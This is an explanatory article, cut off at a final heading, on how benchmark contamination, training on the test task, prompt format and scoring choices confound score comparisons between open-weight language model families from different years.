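# Benchmark contamination and format sensitivity when comparing open-weight model families from different years

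## What a comparison between model families measures

An open-weight model is a language model with parameters (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download and run. Its training data may or may not be public. A closed model's parameters are private, and people can use it only through an interface its developer controls. Developers usually release open-weight models in families of several sizes that share a name and a similar training recipe. Examples include Pythia and Llama 2, both from 2023, and Qwen 2.5, from 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes a current family with five sizes.

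Released models stay available, so anyone can give a family from 2023 and a family from 2026 the same public test and rank them by score. The newer one usually scores higher. It may be more capable, but its training data may also have included the test questions, its developer may have trained it specifically for that kind of task, and the prompt or the scoring code may suit it better. A single pair of scores is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

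Researchers use such rankings to choose a model to build on, and most comparative work now includes open-weight families. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that an open-weight family appeared in 87.2% of the 2026 papers that used several model families and in 44.0% of those that used only one. Other people use the scores to measure progress. Hugging Face inferred from some 7,400 evaluated models in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024) that open models were getting smaller and better at once. Governments also watch open models, partly because nobody can recall one after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through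 most of 2025. AISI ran its own tasks, but most comparisons between families rely on public tests, which model developers can also read.

### From a question to a score

Most families contain both base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model is the product of pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents gathered up to a date called the training cutoff. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that the developer has trained further to answer requests, usually in a fixed conversation layout called the chat template. A base model only continues text, so it may not answer a bare question. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that evaluators therefore put worked examples before the question, customarily five for MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school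 mathematics problems.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The evaluator turns each question into a prompt, runs the model on it, uses a rule to mark the output right or wrong, and averages the marks. The prompt format is everything in the prompt that can vary without changing the question's content, such as the wording of the instructions, the separators, the option labels and the worked examples.

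A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?* describes two ways to get a score from these probabilities. The evaluator can have the model write an answer and use a program to extract the final result, as is usual for GSM8K, or read the probabilities the model assigns to answers supplied in advance.

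For questions with options, the second method comes in two formats. Here is a school science question in multiple-choice format:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. nitrogen
Answer:
```

The scoring code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's choice. To get the mark, the model has to weigh the options against each other, and it also has to connect the right option with its letter. In cloze format the options disappear from the prompt:

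```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Answer:
```

The code now appends "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "helium" and "nitrogen" in turn and records the probability the model assigns to each. The model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so it doesn't need to know how to use answer letters.

Cloze scoring puts long answers at a disadvantage because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Suppose "helium" is one token with a log-probability of −3.0, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −3.2. Helium has the higher total, but dividing by the number of tokens puts carbon dioxide ahead, at −1.6 against −3.0. Evaluators also divide by the number of characters, or compare each answer's probability with and without the question. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues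 (2024) found that no single correction was best on every benchmark. They also note that no correction fixes an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense when the model can't see the other options.

The choice between the two formats changes scores a great deal. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families in both formats, without worked examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with lettered options and 40.1% in cloze format. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short passage, they did better in cloze format, averaging 70.8% compared with 34.4% with lettered options. Random guessing scores 25% on either test, so the lettered HellaSwag results alone would suggest that these models could barely do the task.

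### A public ranking: the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. It was the best-known attempt to rank families of these models on equal terms. A team at the company had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible, because developers gave numbers without code and often used prompts they had tuned to make their own model look better. So the team ran every model through one setup, with the same questions in the same order and a fixed version of the scoring library. By mid-2024 it had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and the leaderboard had drawn over two million visitors in ten months.

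The first version used MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC (school science questions), among others. It presented MMLU questions with lettered options, and ARC and HellaSwag questions in cloze format. Testing every model with the same setup removes differences in procedure, but the procedure may still suit some models better than others.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard. One reason was that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, which left little room to tell good models apart. Another was that some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had been included in some instruction-tuning datasets. Hugging Face also mentioned mistakes in the answer keys and a scoring fault that penalised wordy models. It defined contamination as training on benchmark data "or on data very similar to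 benchmark data". This definition covers two problems that need different remedies, so the terms below distinguish them.

The six new tests were harder. MMLU-Pro, for instance, offers ten options where MMLU has four, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions that users can download only after passing an access gate. The operators also rescaled each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, which can reverse a ranking by itself. In their example, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. But A's 52 is barely above the 50 expected from guessing, so after rescaling B leads by about 5 to 2.

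An early result from the leaderboard's new version shows that even a gap within one family can be hard to interpret. After rescaling, the base model Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 on GPQA, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 4.92. Hugging Face wondered whether the tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. A prompt that suited the base model better would produce the same pattern. Hugging Face wrote in its later guide that GPQA, one of the replacement tests, was starting to suffer from contamination too. The leaderboard is now an archive, which covers more than 11,000 models according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

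### What the gap between two scores contains

A confound is something other than capability that differs between the compared models and moves their scores. Four of them matter for families from different years, and with these a score can be written as:

> score = capability + exposure + practice + format fit + scoring fit + sampling error

Capability here is the share of such questions that the model would answer correctly if nothing else helped or hindered it. Exposure is the gain from benchmark contamination, which means that the training data contains the test's own items, word for word or closely reworded. Practice is the gain from test-task training, which means training on data that resembles the benchmark's tasks but does not include its items. Format fit is the gain or loss from the prompt format, and scoring fit is the gain or loss from how the code reads and grades the model's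 output.

Subtracting the older family's score from the newer one's gives the gap, and every term comes along (Δ stands for newer minus older):

> gap = Δcapability + Δexposure + Δpractice + Δformat fit + Δscoring fit + Δsampling error

A 12-point lead might be entirely capability, or it might equally be 3 points of capability, 5 of practice, 2 of exposure and 2 of format fit. Each term affects the lead only by how much it differs between the two families, so a leaked test doesn't distort the comparison if it raised both scores by the same amount. Equal increases are unlikely when one family's training data ends years before the other's.

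Sampling error is the best understood of these terms. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Readers mostly care about the latter, which a finite test can only estimate. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half the problems in a 164-problem coding test. At the same accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the formula gives 0.4 points. Two models that take the same test share its easy and hard questions, so comparing them question by question usually gives a tighter estimate of the gap, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting those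 paired differences. When models write out their answers with some randomness, scores also vary between runs. Lambert gives a standard deviation between runs of 0.22 points for MMLU and 1.48 for GPQA.

A longer test reduces sampling error but not the other terms. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows with simulations that error bars that leave out the choice of prompt miss the true value more often as the number of questions grows, because they narrow around a number that is slightly off. A 5-point gap on MMLU is far too large to be luck, but that alone does not make it a gap in capability.

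The terms in the sum depend on one another, though. Suppose a tenth of a test has leaked and a model answers every leaked question correctly. The leak adds 6 points if the model would otherwise have got 40% of them right, but only 1 point if it would have got 90% right. The same leak raises a stronger model's score less, so nobody can measure the contamination effect once and subtract it from every score.

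The effects of practice and format are also hard to separate. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on the harder part of ARC. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used cloze format, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4 and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2. In the document Meta published with Llama 3, which used lettered options and the same number of worked examples, they scored 67.6 and 78.6. The newer model's lead grew from 0.8 points to 11, though neither model changed. Those ten extra points cannot be cleanly divided between format fit and practice, because training on lettered questions helps only when the prompt has letters. Messing's statistical model allows for this with interaction terms, including one for a prompt wording that helps one model more than another.

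The breakdown is still useful for deciding what an experiment must change and what it must hold constant. Using questions that no model can have seen eliminates exposure, and training every model equally on the task before testing evens out practice. Neither step corrects for a prompt that suits only one of the families.

### Holding pretraining compute fixed

Larger models trained on more text tend to score higher, whatever year they were released. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found this effect so strong in Open LLM Leaderboard data that a standard statistical method for extracting capabilities from test scores largely recovered model size instead. Size raises capability itself, so it is not a confound in the sense above. But people often compare models from different years to learn whether developers have become better at training models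 or have just spent more, and differences in size make that harder to tell.

The usual measure of spending is pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes:

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations. By parameter count the two are in different leagues, yet they cost nearly the same to train. (In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N counts the parameters in use.)

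The right basis for comparing models depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to run cares about its size, which largely determines the running cost. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* accordingly advises comparing models with similar parameter counts, at the same numerical precision, and base models with base models. Equal compute is a fairer basis for judging training recipes, provided that the developer has disclosed the number of training tokens. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) included only models with disclosed token counts, 56 base models in all, and plotted their accuracy against compute. Before adjustment, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at similar compute, but this lead turned out to come more from training on the test task than from better use of compute.

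## How release date determines what a model could have seen

A model can only have memorised a test question that was in its training data, so release dates limit which benchmarks could have contaminated it. Test questions usually get into training data in four steps. Researchers publish a benchmark, often as a public download. Other people copy its questions into code repositories, forum threads and new datasets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes this copying as quick and hard to undo. Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, save some of the copies. Developers then filter the saved pages and train on what is left. Many of them start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web crawls.

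*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced leaked questions back to the pages that held them. One GPQA question was in a blog post that quoted it as a sample. Most of the leaked GSM8K questions came from a single dataset on Hugging Face, whose makers had reused the questions and put deliberate errors into the worked solutions. Other questions were online before the benchmark came out, so even a model trained before then could have seen them. The AIME 2024 test consists of problems from a US mathematics competition, which also appear on a website for competitors, and some MMLU questions appear on a site of practice questions.

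### Four families and three benchmarks

The table compares each family's pretraining data cutoff with the publication dates of three benchmarks. "Possible" means only that the benchmark was published before the cutoff.

| Family | Release | Pretraining data ends | MMLU (September 2020) | GSM8K (October 2021) | GPQA (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | April 2023 | 2020 | barely possible | no | no |
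| Llama 2 | July 2023 | September 2022 | possible | possible | no |
| Qwen 2.5 | September 2024 | not disclosed | possible | possible | possible |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | January 2025 | possible | possible | possible |

Pythia and Llama 2 came out three months apart, but Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public text collection that ends in 2020, while Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2. GSM8K appeared between those dates, so only Llama 2's training data could have included it. Comparing the two families by release year would miss this difference. Current models can also have a long delay between cutoff and release. NVIDIA lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, and Google (2026) released the family in the EU 15 months later, in April 2026. Alibaba has published no cutoff for Qwen 2.5, so its release date is the only firm limit on what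 its training data could include.

### Counting test questions in training corpora

To find out which questions training corpora really contain, someone has to search them. Xu and colleagues built a compressed index that can look up an exact string in terabytes of text within seconds, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. For each question, they took 50-character stretches of text, starting a new one at each word, and calculated the share that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

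> η = stretches found at least once ÷ all stretches in the question

They call a question dirty if η is at least 80%, suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%, and clean if it is below 20%. A question with 40 stretches is dirty if at least 32 of them turn up. The rule does not cover the answer, which may be a single letter or number. For reading tests such as SQuAD, they looked up the passage instead of the question. For tests with more than 1,000 items, they checked a sample of 1,000.

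The table gives the percentage of dirty items in four corpora. DCLM-baseline is a filtered public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and the last two columns are single, unfiltered crawls.

| Benchmark | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | Following crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
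| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GSM8K came out in October 2021, but DCLM-baseline, which runs to 2022, contains almost none of it, which shows how long copying can take. By contrast, MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, but 5.9% of its questions were already in the Pile, partly because it extends MMLU and reuses older material.

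A dirty question is also less of a problem if its answer is missing from the corpus. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the dirty questions, it found the exact answer alongside the question in 82.6% of cases for DCLM-baseline and 58% for the January 2025 crawl. However, the search can miss contamination, including reworded copies, because it is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches. The counts also describe public corpora, and a developer who trains on one of them may remove known test questions first or add other data that contains more.

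### Why a newer crawl can contain fewer leaked questions

The January 2025 crawl is more than two years newer than DCLM-baseline but contains about half as many dirty MMLU questions and about a third as many dirty ARC-Challenge questions. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because DCLM-baseline is larger (17 TB against 9 TB) and is a high-quality selection from a decade of crawls. One copy anywhere in a pool makes a question dirty, so adding a crawl can raise the count but never lower it. A crawl from 2016 may still contain a quiz page that had disappeared by 2025.

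Filtering can make leaked questions a larger share of the training data by removing other text at a higher rate. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that only 2.1% of the original pool survives the steps that produce DCLM-baseline, which remove duplicates and keep the pages that a classifier rates as high quality. *Gaperon* (2025) used four such classifiers to score every document in a large web corpus that included benchmark items. The classifiers that make training more efficient also ranked the benchmark items higher. If a filter keeps the top 2% of a pool and every leaked question survives, leaked questions become 50 times as common in the remaining text.

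However, a benchmark can overlap with a filtered corpus without leakage. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an audit of samples from four corpora, in which MMLU had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. The matches were shared passages of encyclopedic text and contained no leaked answers.

Contamination also depends heavily on which pages a crawler fetches. Between the January 2025 crawl and the next, the dirty share of SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0%, while that of GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. The web cannot have changed that much in a few weeks. Most of the leaked GSM8K questions came from one dataset, so a crawl that missed it would lose most of them. A later cutoff therefore increases the number of questions a model could have seen, but the number it did see depends on the developer's choice of crawls and filters. That number differs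 even among base models of the same year.

### Scores on tests from before and after training

If exposure raises scores, models should do better on tests released before their training data was collected than on tests released afterward. Li and Flanigan (2024) checked this in *Task Contamination* using 16 classification datasets and 12 models released between 2020 and 2023, seven of them open-weight. Because these models were weak by today's standards, Li and Flanigan compared their scores with the majority baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the most common label.

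Li and Flanigan tested 192 pairs of model and dataset. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 pairs and newer in the other 56. Models beat the baseline more often on the older datasets, and the difference was significant at the 99% level. In 51 of the 56 pairs with newer datasets, Li and Flanigan also failed to get the model to produce examples of the task from memory. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those 51 pairs.

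To check whether the newer datasets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, and measured a language model's accuracy on each remaining dataset after training it on that task. Accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001, so the year explained 0.1% of the variation).

This control doesn't account for differences between the models. Li and Flanigan say their method is likely to catch contamination but also likely to raise false alarms, because other things improve with time. By the dates they list, the four models with the oldest training data make up half of the newer pairs but only about a quarter of the older ones, so the weakest models pull down the newer group. Comparing old and new datasets within each model avoids this problem, and the difference was still significant at the 95% level. But the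 latest models had only a few newer datasets.

Comparing dates can also miss contamination. FOMC, a dataset of financial texts, came out after the GPT-3 models' training cutoff, yet some of them could produce examples from it. Its creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing, and OpenAI may have trained on what they sent. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids this risk because it sends nothing to the developer.

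This study's evidence is weaker for open-weight models. Their average accuracy on datasets from before 2021 stayed near the majority baseline and rose only slightly as training data became more recent, while the GPT-3 models improved a lot. Li and Flanigan also counted any training examples of a task as contamination, so their result combines the effects of exposure to benchmark data and practice on the task.

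### Stated and detected cutoffs

Comparisons like these depend on knowing when the training data ended, and developers' statements about this may be unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimated cutoffs by testing what models know about the news. It used 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average grade dropped sharply.

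| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected drops | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 |
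| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | none given | none found | December 2023 |

For all six models with a stated cutoff, knowledge of the news ended before that date, and for gpt-oss-120b it ended ten months before. Asking a model for its cutoff is no better, since gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years before the detected one. Detecting the cutoff from a drop in scores also has limits with small models. Gemma 3 4B averaged only 0.36 out of 2 even before its drop, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B declined to answer 87% of the questions, which left too few correct answers to find a drop.

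Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops was trained in two phases, first on older data and then on a smaller amount of newer text. That may be right for some models, but models from nine developers have a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed phase in the same month. A shared factor, such as the question set or the coverage of public web crawls, seems a more plausible cause of that drop.

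The release date is the only safe limit on which benchmarks a model could have seen, because the parameters of a downloaded model do not change afterwards. The detected cutoff should not replace the stated one for this purpose. It shows when a model's knowledge of the news becomes thin, but a model that has read little text from 2024 could still have read a benchmark file from that year. Later training stages can also use newer data. Meta says that some of Llama 2's tuning data is from as late as July 2023, ten months after the pretraining cutoff.

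### Why release year is not a cause

Release year correlates with several things that affect scores, including pretraining compute. By the formula and token counts given earlier, Llama 3 8B took about 8.6 times as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 7B, a model of nearly the same size released nine months earlier.

Data filtering also changed, and it affects the score gap between older and newer models through both learning efficiency and contamination. OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 are successive families from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. OLMo 2 had more contamination than OLMo 1, and *Gaperon* suggests the change of quality classifier as an explanation. If that is right, a filter that helps a model learn more from each token also exposes it to more test questions. Comparing the two families at equal compute would not separate these effects.

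Many developers now also mix questions and answers written for instruction tuning into the pretraining data. A "base model" from 2026 may therefore have been trained on question-and-answer examples of a kind that was missing from a 2023 base model's training data.

Post-training can change scores substantially even when the base model is the same. Alpaca and Vicuna are tuned versions of LLaMA, released a month after it. Across the 16 datasets in Li and Flanigan's study, the difference in accuracy from LLaMA ranged from −13.5% to +24.2% for Alpaca and from −23.2% to +11.3% for Vicuna. Some of the gains were on tasks that appeared in the tuning data. Vicuna's tuning data contained 33 examples of the task in RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy on RTE rose by 10.6%. But Alpaca gained most on a dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples in its tuning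 data.

Adding compute to a regression of scores on release year would remove only the first of these differences. The coefficient on year would still combine the effects of filtering, instruction data, post-training and exposure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a regression on training date and then needed an experiment to find out what the date was a proxy for.

### Developers report different tests

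Old and new families often have few published scores in common. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identified 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models, most of them open-weight, during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

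The data cover one year, so they don't directly show how benchmark choices change over time. But about 60% of the benchmarks came out in 2024 or 2025, so the developers of Pythia and Llama 2 could not have reported scores on them in 2023. MMLU was still the sixth most popular benchmark for open-weight models in 2025, but GSM8K was not among the 15 most popular overall. The benchmarks that old and new families share tend to be the older ones, which have had the most time to leak.

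Developers can fill the gap by running an older model on the new tests, but they may go back only one generation. Google's launch results for Gemma 4, reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*, include one earlier model, Gemma 3 27B. It scored 20.8% on AIME 2026, and Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2%. The competition took place after both models' stated cutoffs, so leaked questions probably don't explain the difference. But Google ran Gemma 4 in a mode that reasons at length before answering, and lists no such mode for Gemma 3, so the 68-point difference reflects a change in post-training as well as any improvement in the base model. To get a Llama 2 score on the same test, someone would have to download the model, run it and choose a prompt that a model from 2023 can follow.

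## How much a seen test item raises a score

A test question can be in a model's training data without changing the model's score. The model might have answered it correctly anyway, or the question might have appeared only once among trillions of tokens and had no lasting effect on the model. Searching the training data can show that a question was there, but working out how many points it added requires knowing what the same model would have scored without it.

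Released models rarely allow that comparison. *Gaperon* reports that Llama 2 7B scored 3.9 points higher on MMLU questions found in OLMo 2's training data than on the rest, although Meta trained Llama 2 on a different corpus. Those questions may have leaked into Meta's data as well, or they may be easier. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used release dates as a stand-in for exposure, adjusting for each model's scores on all other benchmarks, but kept this only as a preliminary check. Its main design makes the comparison within each question.

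Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by putting test items into the training data themselves and keeping a second model that never sees them.

### Facts that nobody can guess

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 "task families", each a small programming task in three versions. Half are in SQL and half in Python. Each task has a gap and four options for filling it. A Python task might ask for all records above a threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. The prompt shows the task, the options and an arbitrary key. A table hidden from the model links the key to the right option.

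Singh tested every option in advance by running the code on hidden data, and kept a task only if the right option always gave the correct output and each wrong option failed at least a quarter of the time. Nothing in the prompt helps a model work out the answer, so a model that has not learned the private table has to guess. Before any extra training, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B answered correctly 24.6% to 25.0% of the time.

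Singh then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that sit on top of a model and leave its own parameters unchanged. For each model and language, adapter A learned the answers to one half of the tasks and adapter B the answers to the other half. Both also trained on the same unrelated material. Every task therefore has one adapter that saw its answer and one that did not, and the effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

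> effect = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s* − *u*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks (1,024 per language), *s* is the share of 16 attempts that the adapter that saw the answer got right, and *u* is the same share for the other adapter. A task with 6 right answers from the first adapter and 4 from the second contributes 12.5 points to the average. Both numbers come from the same task, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

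| Model and language | Accuracy, not seen | Accuracy, seen | Effect | Effect when paraphrased | Effect when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

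The paraphrased versions change the wording, and the restructured ones rename the tables, columns or data fields. All twelve effects are positive, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The larger model gained more than the smaller one in SQL but less in Python, so even in this tightly controlled setting, exposure does not add a fixed number of points.

The gains on reworded tasks are less surprising because all three versions of a task keep the same key. A model that has memorised the link between key and value can use it however the task is worded, but real benchmark questions have no such key.

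These effect sizes don't apply to ordinary leaks either. Each fact appeared 32 times in each of two layouts, in a short round of fine-tuning just before the test. A question leaked on the web usually enters during pretraining, and the model then trains on much more text. Singh also ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and different settings would probably have produced different effects. Each half had only one adapter, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

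### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to pretraining data. They trained a separate model for each combination of size (34 to 344 million parameters) and number of copies (0 to 3,162). With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to reach.

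A single copy did make the models assign a higher probability to the reference solutions. Almost all of them did better on this measure than the fitted curves predict for a clean model with unlimited compute. But a model can assign a solution a higher probability and still answer incorrectly. To answer correctly from memory, it has to reproduce the whole solution, and solutions in MATH run from 15 to 1,949 tokens. If a model samples each token according to its probabilities and always gives the memorised token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 15-token solution 86% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

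The effect of contamination depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models.

It takes far fewer copies to raise scores on tests with short answers. *Hubble* (2025) released pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data contained inserted passages, including test items. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and PopQA (short factual questions). But when some items were inserted in multiple-choice format and the test presented them as a gap to fill, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Exposure and format fit therefore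 interact, and a leak can raise or lower a score depending on the prompt.

Fine-tuning can also change the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems and measured how well they predicted the test solutions. Models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set improved, while those pretrained on more got worse, because they lost memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. If an instruction-tuned model scores below its base model, the tuning may therefore have erased memorised test solutions without damaging real ability.

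### Timing and model size

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained larger models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, both on 325 billion tokens, and tested them on translation. They first removed the test examples that already overlapped with their public training data, about 10% of the total. They then trained a clean model of each size and branched contaminated versions off it, inserting test sentences with their reference translations into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times.

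Kocyigit and colleagues measured the results in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. Contamination added up to 30 BLEU points at 8 billion parameters and about 9 at 1 billion. Inserting only the original sentences, or only their translations, had small and inconsistent effects. They also ran the following year's edition of the test, which they had not inserted, to check whether the models had become better translators. Gains on that edition were up to 26 points smaller, so most of the largest gains came from memory.

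The timing of exposure also affected scores. When 100 copies of the test were inserted 30% of the way through training, the 8-billion-parameter model's German-to-English score peaked at about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 steps. Copies inserted at the 90% mark produced a lower peak but a larger gain at the end of training. Copies spread evenly over training left the largest final gain. Accidental leaks probably resemble this last case most closely, since developers usually shuffle their data.

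Some models were too weak to benefit. Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately left Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training data, and the larger model still scored below 2 BLEU in these languages after training on 100 copies of the test.

### How exposure fades

A leaked question raises a model's score less if the model is later trained on enough new text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, into pretraining data and held back 10,000 others for comparison. The table gives accuracy (%) for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount.

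| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a test item raised scores by nearly 16 points in the two largest models. Training on more tokens per parameter weakens the effect, and most current models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount of 20. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but Bordt and colleagues detected no gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, they inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with clean data. After about five further Chinchilla amounts, even 144 copies made no measurable difference.

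Later training removes the advantage on leaked questions only if the text is new. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. What the model learned at one step shrinks along with them. With a constant learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the share of an update that directly remains after *T* further steps is:

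> remaining share = (1 − γλ)^*T*

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They relied on the training settings for these estimates because testing the models directly would have cost too much.

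In a direct test, adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

These results also suggest that the larger model in the translation experiment may have gained more partly because it had less new text per parameter to dilute the leak. Kocyigit and colleagues trained both models on the same 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model but only twice the Chinchilla amount for the larger one.

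Forgetting gives little protection against leaks near the end of training, when developers increasingly use their question-and-answer data. For example, *Gaperon* followed OLMo 2 in raising the share of instruction-like data, reaching about 20% for its last 100 billion tokens.

### Training on the tests at the end

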